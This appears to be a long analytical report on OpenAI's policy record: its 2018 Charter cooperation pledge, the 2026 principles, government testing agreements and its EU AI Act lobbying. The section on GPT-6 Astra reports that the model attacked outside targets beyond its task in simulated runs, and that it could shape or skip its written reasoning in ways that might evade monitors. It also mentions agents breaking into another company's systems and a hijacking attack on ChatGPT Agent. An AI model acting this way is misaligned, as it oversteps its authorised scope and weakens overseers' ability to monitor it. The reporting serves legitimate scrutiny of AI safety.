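# OpenAI's lobbying record and its Charter pledge to cooperate with policy institutions

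## What did the OpenAI Charter promise about working with policy institutions?

In April 2018 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles of about 400 words. Under the heading "Cooperative orientation", it promised to cooperate with other research and policy institutions and to seek a global community that would work on the problems of advanced AI together. The wording of this pledge is looser than it first seems. Since then, OpenAI has signed agreements with government testing institutes, lobbied on the European Union's AI Act and on bills in American states, served subpoenas on nonprofit groups that criticised it and, in 2026, called for mandatory rules.

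### OpenAI in April 2018

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. According to a scholar of nonprofit accountability in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, its original purpose was to benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free. By the spring of 2018 it had produced algorithms and code, tools for other researchers, some public policy work and a system that could beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2. When it made its pledge, it had no commercial arm and almost nothing on sale that a law could restrict. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money its models would need, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. It reorganised again in October 2025, and a nonprofit foundation now owns about a quarter of the stock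 in a public benefit corporation, which must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders.

OpenAI's Charter set out a strategy that staff had developed over two years with outside advice. It was meant to guide OpenAI throughout the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One worry was about money. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources", so it declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. OpenAI also worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

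Within days of the Charter's publication, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, attached its full text to the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), which he gave to a House of Representatives subcommittee on 18 April. He told the members that it should become easier and more acceptable for private actors to commit publicly to such standards. OpenAI presented its principles to legislators as an example for others, so it can hardly object if legislators later hold it to those principles.

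### "Cooperative orientation", clause by clause

The section opens with "We will actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions." The promise has no conditions and no end date. "Actively" commits OpenAI to more than responding when contacted, and "other" places it among the research and policy institutions, as their peer. That description suited a nonprofit laboratory that published papers and policy reports, but it suits a company less well once some of those institutions are writing rules for it.

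After a semicolon, OpenAI makes a weaker commitment, to "seek to create" a global community to address AGI's global challenges. It could fail to create one and still keep its word, so the fair test is whether it tried, and how hard.

In the second paragraph, OpenAI committed itself to providing public goods "that help society navigate the path to AGI". Public goods are things that anyone may use and that one person's use does not exhaust. In 2018 the main one was research, most of which OpenAI published. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" and sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" to become more important. It promised no particular amount of policy research. But its commitment to public goods was constant, and research on safety, policy and standards was the only replacement it offered for the technical work it would no longer publish.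 The paragraph therefore implies that OpenAI would owe the public more of this research as it published less technical work.

In the preceding section, "Technical leadership", OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Critics could quote this as a demotion of policy work. The word "alone" supports a milder reading, that advocacy was part of the job but OpenAI thought it would carry little influence without strong systems of its own. On either reading, OpenAI faces the same tension as a builder of frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and laws usually identify them by training compute or cost. A laboratory that builds them knows things about them that a legislature or think tank cannot find out unaided, which makes its cooperation valuable, but it also has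 the most to lose from rules on such models.

### What OpenAI left open

The Charter uses the word "policy" three times but never uses "government", "law", "legislation" or "regulation". It doesn't mention critics or lobbying. Lobbying means direct attempts to influence legislators or officials on particular rules, and lobbyists must by law disclose some of these attempts. OpenAI's current web page *Our approach to public policy* describes the company's "direct lobbying and advocacy" as "providing policymakers with insight into AI and its societal impacts". This description nearly matches the cooperation promised in 2018, but it leaves out that lobbyists also ask policymakers for something.

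The Charter's "policy institutions" could mean think tanks and university centres, standards bodies, or governments. The pairing with "research" suggests think tanks and universities, and few people would call a parliament a policy institution. But Clark's testimony, the best evidence of what OpenAI had in mind that month, points to a wider meaning. Some of the work he described was the kind think tanks do, such as a report on malicious uses of AI that OpenAI had just published with a range of outside contributors, and the AI Index, a measurement project within a long-running Stanford study. Most of his requests, though, concerned the government. He wanted more dialogue between AI researchers and congressional staff, political appointees and federal agencies, and he offered to help run a workshop in Washington. He suggested that one agency, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and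 Technology, take the lead in measuring AI progress for the government. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced more than 700 reports on technologies of interest to the government between 1972 and 1995.

So OpenAI very probably meant to include governments among these institutions, mainly as partners in measurement, forecasting and discussion. The Charter does not directly address what OpenAI would owe governments once they began to draft laws about the company.

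### Three readings of the pledge

On a narrow reading, OpenAI promised only joint research and information sharing. This reading adds the least to the Charter's wording. The paragraph on public goods is about exactly these things, as were most of Clark's proposals. But read this way, the pledge rules out very little. OpenAI could lawfully fight every AI bill in every legislature and still keep the pledge, so long as it continued to publish safety research and talk to standards bodies.

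On a middle reading, the promise covers lawmaking and requires candour and good faith. OpenAI may oppose a bill, but it must tell lawmakers what it knows, give the same reasons in private as in public, and tolerate organised disagreement. This fits the ordinary meaning of "cooperate", since misleading an institution is not cooperating with it. The rest of the Charter supports this reading, because an organisation with a primary duty to humanity and a promise to minimise conflicts of interest should be held to a higher standard than a trade association when its interests diverge from the public's. One objection is that OpenAI wrote of conflicts among "employees and stakeholders" and may never have had lobbying in mind. It is also hard for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI is acting in good faith.

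On the strong reading, cooperation means support for binding rules. The best argument for this reading is OpenAI's own fear of a race. A rule that binds every laboratory might stop a race that one laboratory's restraint cannot, and a global community that dealt with AGI's challenges would presumably need some common rules. Clark slightly supported this reading when he told the subcommittee that norms agreed within the field could become "templates for law".

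Elsewhere he gave the strong reading much less support. He wanted norms first partly so that Congress would not "end up needing to do reactive regulation". He argued that traditional control regimes did not seem to apply to software that spreads widely and runs on standard hardware, and he praised research on bias for putting checks on AI development "without the need for hard laws". OpenAI's own remedy for the race was also private, an agreement with another project under which OpenAI would step aside. The strong reading therefore credits OpenAI with a view that its own witness did not hold that same month.

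The middle reading is the most reasonable standard for a company's political conduct. The narrow reading doesn't cover lobbying, and under the strong one every objection to a bad bill would be a breach. The strong reading is fairer for the later years, though, because by 2026 OpenAI was itself asking for mandatory rules, and its actions can be compared with those requests.

### Five measures of cooperation

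A reading of the pledge is useless without conduct to set beside it. Five kinds of conduct are at least partly visible from outside.

1. Agreement between public and private positions. The comparison is between what OpenAI's executives say in hearings and blog posts and what its staff ask for in letters, meetings and proposed amendments. A mismatch is strong evidence of bad faith. The lack of one is weaker evidence of good faith, since private papers come to light only now and then.
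2. Access and information for public bodies. Here the matter is whether government testers get to examine OpenAI's models, how early and how thoroughly, and what else OpenAI tells them. This comes closest to the narrow reading, and OpenAI's 2018 words on sharing research apply to it most directly.
3. The effect of the changes OpenAI asked for. An amendment can make a rule clearer or easier to pass, and it can also empty the rule of content. What counts is the law that would have resulted, whatever OpenAI said about its aims.
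4. Conduct toward critics. The Charter contains no promise to them as such, but a nonprofit that works on AI policy is a policy institution on any of the three readings, and some of these nonprofits are critics of OpenAI. A company can answer their arguments. It can also raise the cost of making them.
5. Work across borders. This takes up the "global community" clause, where the question is what OpenAI tried to build and whether it treated foreign governments' rules as part of the common work.

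Federal preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, shows why a policy's effects need to be measured separately from a company's sincerity. A company may sincerely want a national standard, as OpenAI (2026) does in its June policy agenda, but whether the change leaves the public with more protection depends on how strict the federal rule is and which state laws it displaces.

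The measures will sometimes conflict. OpenAI could open its models to government testers and in the same month press a legislature to drop a testing requirement. In such cases, concessions against the company's commercial interest are stronger evidence about the pledge than access it would have granted anyway to get free expert advice or a good name with regulators, though such access is still cooperation.

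### The 2026 principles

On 26 April 2026, eight years after the Charter, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter. The two texts compare as follows.

| Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity; helping others to achieve this also counts as success | The same mission, without the part about others |
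| Use influence over AGI for the benefit of all; avoid undue concentration of power | Democratization: resist the consolidation of power; key decisions through democratic processes, not just by AI labs |
| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; minimise conflicts of interest | No counterpart |
| Do the research that makes AGI safe and spread it across the field | Make safe systems and continue alignment work |
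| Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | No such promise; an expectation of periods of collaboration, with "other AGI efforts" among the partners |
| Stay at the cutting edge, since advocacy alone would be insufficient | No direct counterpart; wide access, step-by-step deployment and very large infrastructure |
| Cooperate with other research and policy institutions | Resilience: work with other companies, ecosystems, governments and society on new risks |
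| Seek a global community | International agencies among the partners in periods of collaboration |
| Provide public goods; share safety, policy and standards research | OpenAI Foundation money for resilience; help in securing open-source software; nothing on publishing research |
| No clause on changing the principles | Adaptability: openness about when, how and why they change |

Two of the five principles have little to do with the old text. Empowerment is about giving users wide latitude while minimising harm, and universal prosperity covers cheap computing power and perhaps "new economic models" for governments to consider.

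The change to the cooperation pledge is mixed. Altman's post drops the phrase "research and policy institutions", so the think tanks and nonprofits that study the company are no longer explicitly included and now fall under "society". It also drops the promise to share policy and standards research, which OpenAI had said would help make up for a decline in its technical publishing. The post mentions governments three times, whereas the Charter never does, but it doesn't use the word "policy".

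The new text is more demanding of OpenAI than the old in two places. Under its first principle, key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and "not just" from AI labs, so OpenAI would violate that principle if it misled a legislature. This gives the middle reading more support than it had in 2018. At the end of the passage on resilience, Altman also wrote that he expected periods in which OpenAI must collaborate with governments, international agencies and rival AGI projects to make sure that serious problems have been "sufficiently solved" before it goes any further. The Charter gave governments no role in deciding whether work should continue. But this is an expectation about the future, and Altman left it to OpenAI to recognise when such a period has begun.

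Journalists mostly noticed what the new principles left out. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, pointed out that the promise to step aside was gone at a time of fierce competition with the AI company Anthropic. A Business Insider analysis, reposted by index.vn, correctly counted twelve mentions of AGI in the 2018 Charter and two in the 2026 post. It also found that OpenAI had moved from making commitments of its own to making suggestions for everybody else. This is partly true. "Commit" or "committed" occurs five times in the Charter and once in the new post, but Altman still wrote "we will" about resisting concentrated power, working with governments and being open when principles change. Business Insider was less convincing when it read a line about trading "some empowerment for more resilience" as a hint that competition would come before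 wide access. Resilience in the post means defence against the risks of AI, so the line suggests caution.

The post is most vulnerable to criticism over its promise to be open about changes. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed that the adaptability principle reserves the right to change course. Altman paired that right with a duty to explain, yet his text drops the Charter's step-aside promise, its fiduciary duty and the wording of its cooperation pledge without explaining why. One can answer that the duty applies only to later changes, or that nothing has been dropped because the Charter still stands.

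The second answer has some support. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website on 24 June 2026, two months after Altman's post, and its four sections matched the copy that Clark gave Congress in 2018. Above them, OpenAI described the Charter in the present tense as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". This is the closest OpenAI comes in these documents to saying that the pledge still applies, though the line may be old text that nobody has revised. OpenAI relies on the newer list to explain its political work. It wrote in its June policy agenda that the five principles "shape" how it engages in public policy, and its public-policy page listed the same five in September without mentioning the Charter.

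OpenAI has therefore neither withdrawn the 2018 pledge nor explained how it relates to the principles of 2026. The company still describes the pledge in the present tense, as a current promise, so it is fair to apply it to conduct after April 2026 as well as before. *People must remain in control of the future*, a further statement of belief published by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and proposes a starting point for shared safety standards.

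## What has OpenAI agreed to with governments and their AI safety institutes?

OpenAI has put access for public bodies in writing more often than any other part of its cooperation pledge. Between July 2023 and September 2026, it made promises to two American administrations and the British government, and at an international summit in Seoul. None of these promises lets a government stop a release. Only the EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, is backed by law.

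### Public promises, 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 OpenAI and six other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft) accepted voluntary commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated. OpenAI promised to have its own staff and outsiders attack its models before release to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). It also promised to share information about risks with governments and competitors, protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained system), develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, which included OpenAI's GPT-4. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues took effect.

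Outsiders could check little beyond what OpenAI did in public, such as publishing model reports. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on what they had disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, against an average of 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, though a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. The companies had no legal obligation to comply, according to the Longterm Wiki. The commitments set no penalty, though the Federal Trade Commission could in theory treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice.

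In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, OpenAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. OpenAI already had such a document, the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels that now include High and Critical.

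The weak point is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The signatories promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in that judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would publicly acknowledge any such change.

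Still, OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence that a voluntary promise has changed what the company did. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the coming model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. It then kept the model's most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September. The framework was not the only pressure on OpenAI, whose agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

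### Agreements with the two institutes

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that Clark had suggested to Congress in 2018 for measuring AI progress. OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, and to work with it on research into testing models and reducing their risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

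Neither side published the full text, so outsiders cannot tell which models count as major, how much notice OpenAI owes the testers or what happens if it gives none. OpenAI has since asked for such agreements to count as compliance with state law, which would make the unpublished terms much more important.

The British arrangement began less formally. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. UK AISI opened that November. In July 2025 OpenAI and the British government signed a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding on data centres, the use of AI in public services, and security research with the institute.

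### How a test before release works

A pre-deployment test begins when the company gives the institute's staff access to a model, usually in the last weeks before its public release. The testers may get a checkpoint, a version saved late in training, and the company can keep adjusting the model after testing starts. If it does, the testers will have evaluated a model similar but not identical to the one released.

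What testers need next depends on what they are trying to learn. To measure how capable a model is, they want it without the refusals and filters that ordinary users meet, because a refusal is scored the same as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, shows how large this effect can be. Astra scored about 63% on one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. To test whether the safeguards hold, testers want them switched on, and they work faster if they can see which layer of protection blocked an attempt.

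The institute then reports to the company, ideally early enough for engineers to fix what it found. The public learns less, and later. It may get a report from the institute or only a summary in the company's system card. The company decides whether to release the model. In Astra's case, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. An institute could object to the company but had no vote on the release.

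### The o1 evaluation

The clearest published example is the joint American and British evaluation of o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The two institutes tested o1 for a limited period before its release on 5 December 2024, and gave OpenAI the results before publishing them on 18 December. The tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development. The institutes also tested four older models, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a score on such tests means little without a comparison.

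The American institute tested the models on 40 public cybersecurity exercises. The o1 model solved 18 (45%), and the best older model solved 14 (35%). o1 solved every exercise that any of the older models had solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had. Another American test measured how much a model could improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning system, with 100% representing the best improvement by humans. The o1 model scored slightly under 50%, about the same as the best older model.

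So o1 was somewhat better at one kind of hacking exercise and no better at improving AI systems. A gap of four exercises out of 40 is small, and a different choice of exercises might have closed it. The institutes called the findings preliminary and warned against reading them as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. The case is stronger evidence of cooperation, because OpenAI let two governments examine a major product before launch, and they published the results under their own names 13 days after the release.

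### Safeguards and agents in 2025

In 2025 the institutes did more work on whether protections could withstand an attacker. OpenAI described this work in September. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and use websites for its user, and later attacked the released product. Its researchers found two security flaws that, combined with a known trick for hijacking AI agents, would have let an attacker take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

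In May 2025, UK AISI began trying to break the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including prototypes of safeguards, versions of the models without some of their protections, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI says it changed its safeguards in response.

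These accounts come from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose. But a company has little reason to invent a flaw that would have let a stranger hijack its customers' sessions, and the outside testers clearly made the product safer here. The cooperation also required little of OpenAI, which got skilled security work from two governments for free.

### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's evaluation of Astra produced findings that were awkward for OpenAI just as it was about to release the model. The institute built a new test of whether Astra would stay within its assignment, using simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra attacked outside targets unrelated to the task. When the testers changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Other AI models simulated the outside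 world, so no real system was at risk.

UK AISI noted that Astra's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the setting was fake and sometimes correctly named flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only what it has correctly identified as a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence about real use. But the institute also noted that models from other companies had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before breaking the limits set for them. It was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the results. In a separate test, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

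The institute also examined how far a supervisor could rely on Astra's chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Astra followed instructions about the form of this working in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics without writing out any working. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor, but UK AISI did not test whether Astra does so.

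OpenAI published all of this in the system card on the day of release, 3 September 2026, along with the limitations the institute noted, which a company trying to hide bad news would not have done. However, OpenAI's headline findings were that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own test, where Astra had a similar opportunity to exceed that scope, it made no attempt to do so. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day for readers who would never open the card, repeats the headline findings but omits the British result. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

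### Late access, short tests and missing reports

Politico reported in April 2024, citing people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having let UK AISI test them first. Anthropic had also released its latest models without such a test. Clark, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Sunak's announcement had set no dates or terms, so the companies could correctly reply that they had broken no promise as worded, though few people who heard him can have understood it that way. The o1 evaluation eight months later was a better response than that argument.

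The complaint about short tests has lasted longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of o3, then close to release, had less than a week. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation helps a company repeat its own tests on each new model, but it helps an outside institute less when the model behaves in new ways and the institute has to design a new test.

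The Astra card supports the critics. Limited time restricted the depth of UK AISI's analysis, and it could not complete its tests of how well a monitor would catch Astra during longer tasks. Apollo Research, a private group that tests models for deception, had three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI released the model despite these limits and published both statements.

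OpenAI has also published safety reports late or not at all. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the model's safety report, called a system card, until August. Deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, came out at the start of February 2025, more than three weeks before its card. GPT-4.1 had no card, and OpenAI said this was because it was not a frontier model. Critics raised the issue again in 2026 because the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 fits the 2023 commitments, which applied only to models beyond the existing frontier. But OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier, and outsiders would need the missing report to check that decision.

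### Pressure from the White House and an unpublished framework

By 2026 the American government was asking for more than the testing agreements gave it. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had abilities like those of Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it. The source also said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew two of its models because of a rare Commerce Department directive.

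If the account is right, Lutnick was asking for approval, which the announcement of the 2024 agreement did not require. OpenAI had strong reasons to agree, since it had government customers and the administration had just acted against a rival. Its cooperation is therefore hard to count as a concession. The episode also shows that a government can influence a company without the legal power to compel it.

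On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would begin to use the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests concern the models' ability to hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting about the rules on 4 August, while smaller laboratories complained. The White House had still not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

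The risk that a developer could train its model on test questions may justify keeping some of them private, but it does not justify hiding who tests, when, and what a company has agreed to do with a bad result. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), argued that the country must not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Because the framework is secret, the public has no such evidence.

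### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for OpenAI, alongside Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The two-page text commits each company to four layers of control:

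1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

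OpenAI already had much of this in place. Its board has had an independent safety committee since 2024, and the Astra card describes internal monitoring and several outside testers. The newer element is an outside audit of the controls themselves, which differs from testing a model for a few days. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The Accord leaves the companies to meet regularly and set the standards. None of its four layers gives CAISI a role or requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. On both points the Accord asks less of OpenAI than the 2023 commitments did, which included sharing information with governments and reporting to the public.

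The Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A breach would therefore bring embarrassment, and only if outsiders learned of it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and committed to the steps regardless, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the laboratories.

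### CAISI after the Accord

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press story, reposted as HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, described the centre as a small office that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also acting director. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

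Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear White House officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems.

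Some of the centre's work is still published. In the autumn its partner Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI, published a chemistry benchmark of 600 questions that the two had developed together. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that even those that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it. Work like this improves the government's tools, but it does not show the public what officials found when they tested a particular OpenAI model.

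OpenAI has backed CAISI, and by August had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request counts in the company's favour, since a stronger CAISI could examine its models more thoroughly and would be less likely to accept only a few days' access. But the agreements are voluntary, so the centre's testers can examine an unreleased model only if OpenAI lets them, however much money Congress provides.

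## Did OpenAI lobby to weaken the EU AI Act?

While the American and British governments relied on voluntary agreements, the European Union was writing a law, the AI Act. OpenAI asked EU officials to remove or narrow parts of the Act that would have placed duties on the company, and the paper containing these requests is public. It is much harder to show that the requests changed the Act, because larger companies and the US government wanted similar things at the same time.

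### The Act's risk tiers

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and sorted AI by risk. It wanted to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. It classed other systems as "high-risk", mostly those meant for sensitive fields listed in the law's Annex III, including education, employment and policing. A company selling a high-risk system would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documents, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before sale. Makers of chatbots and deepfake tools would mainly have to ensure that people knew they were dealing with AI. The proposal placed almost no requirements on other AI systems.

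The draft assigned systems to tiers largely by their intended purpose. The Commission had settled on this approach in a February 2020 white paper, when the debate was about narrower kinds of automated system. As a result, according to *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023), the draft was out of date when it appeared. A program that scores loan applications has one purpose, but GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could summarise, translate, classify and answer questions, and its customers decided what to use it for.

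Lawmakers could therefore either treat a general-purpose model as high-risk because somebody might use it to screen job applicants, or regulate only the screening. The first choice would place the Act's heaviest duties on OpenAI itself, regardless of how most of its customers used the model.

### One hiring tool under three versions of the law

If a software firm had built a tool on GPT-3 to rank job applicants and sold it to a supermarket chain, the duties would have been divided as follows.

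| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Council's draft, June 2022 | Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, which makes GPT-3 | No high-risk duties, unless it sells GPT-3 for hiring | Some high-risk duties for GPT-3 itself, unless it rules out high-risk uses and has no good reason to expect misuse | Keep technical documents, explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
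| The software firm | All the duties of a high-risk provider | The same | The same |
| The supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep its logs | Much the same | Also assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants about it |

The middle column is the one OpenAI objected to. In May 2022 France, then chair of the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, had proposed bringing general-purpose AI into the Act. Under the French text, OpenAI could avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions. It did forbid the use in this example, telling EU officials that it would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job. But the exemption would fail if OpenAI had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Once it learned of a few firms like the one in the example, it might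 have owed high-risk duties for GPT-3 as a whole.

A separate amendment in the European Parliament would have made any system high-risk if it produced text that people could mistake for a person's writing, even if it wasn't part of a hiring tool. Almost everything GPT-3 wrote could meet that description.

The adopted Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as carrying systemic risk. It presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 took roughly a thirtieth of that, so OpenAI would have only the basic duties for it.

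### What OpenAI asked for

The evidence became public in June 2023, when TIME published documents that the Commission had released under freedom of information rules. The accompanying article, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), described two meetings and a seven-page White Paper. Three OpenAI employees, worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk, met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. The company sent the White Paper to the Commission and the Council that September. At the second meeting, on 31 March 2023, it showed officials ChatGPT's safety features and stressed the importance of learning from use after release.

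The contacts began a little earlier. Files the Commission released in response to another request, da Silva's *Exchanges with OpenAI*, include records of a meeting on 13 April 2022 and another in San Francisco.

In the White Paper, OpenAI praised the EU for attempting the law and then asked for four main changes.

1. It wanted to delete the clause that took away the exemption when a company had reason to expect misuse. In its place, a company would keep the exemption if it excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the model, and took "reasonable" steps against the risks.
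2. It wanted Parliament to drop the amendment on human-like text and rely on the rules about labelling AI content, strengthened if necessary.
3. It wanted to update a system for safety reasons without a new conformity assessment. If the update later turned out to be harmful, the company would withdraw it and have it assessed.
4. It wanted the education and employment categories to cover only uses with a material effect on a person's opportunities. A tool that drafts exam questions or job descriptions for a human to edit would fall outside them.

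It also asked for a faster way to add new high-risk uses to the list and supported a proposal to let the Commission remove old ones.

The fourth request is easy to defend. The draft listed "advertising vacancies" as high-risk, but a manager who asks GPT-3 to tidy up a job advert is not judging any applicant. OpenAI agreed that a system used to make hiring decisions, or as a main input to them, should be high-risk. The third request had a sensible aim, and OpenAI had a smaller stake in it than it might seem, since by its own account it might not face conformity assessments as a maker of general-purpose systems.

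The first request matters most. OpenAI argued that the Council's clause would punish companies for looking into misuse, since a company that never looked would never have "sufficient reasons" to expect any. OpenAI was right about this flaw, but its proposed replacement went further than needed to fix it. A company that knew customers were using its model to reject job applicants could have kept its exemption as long as its countermeasures were reasonable, and nobody outside the company would have checked them in advance. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the message was "trust us to self-regulate".

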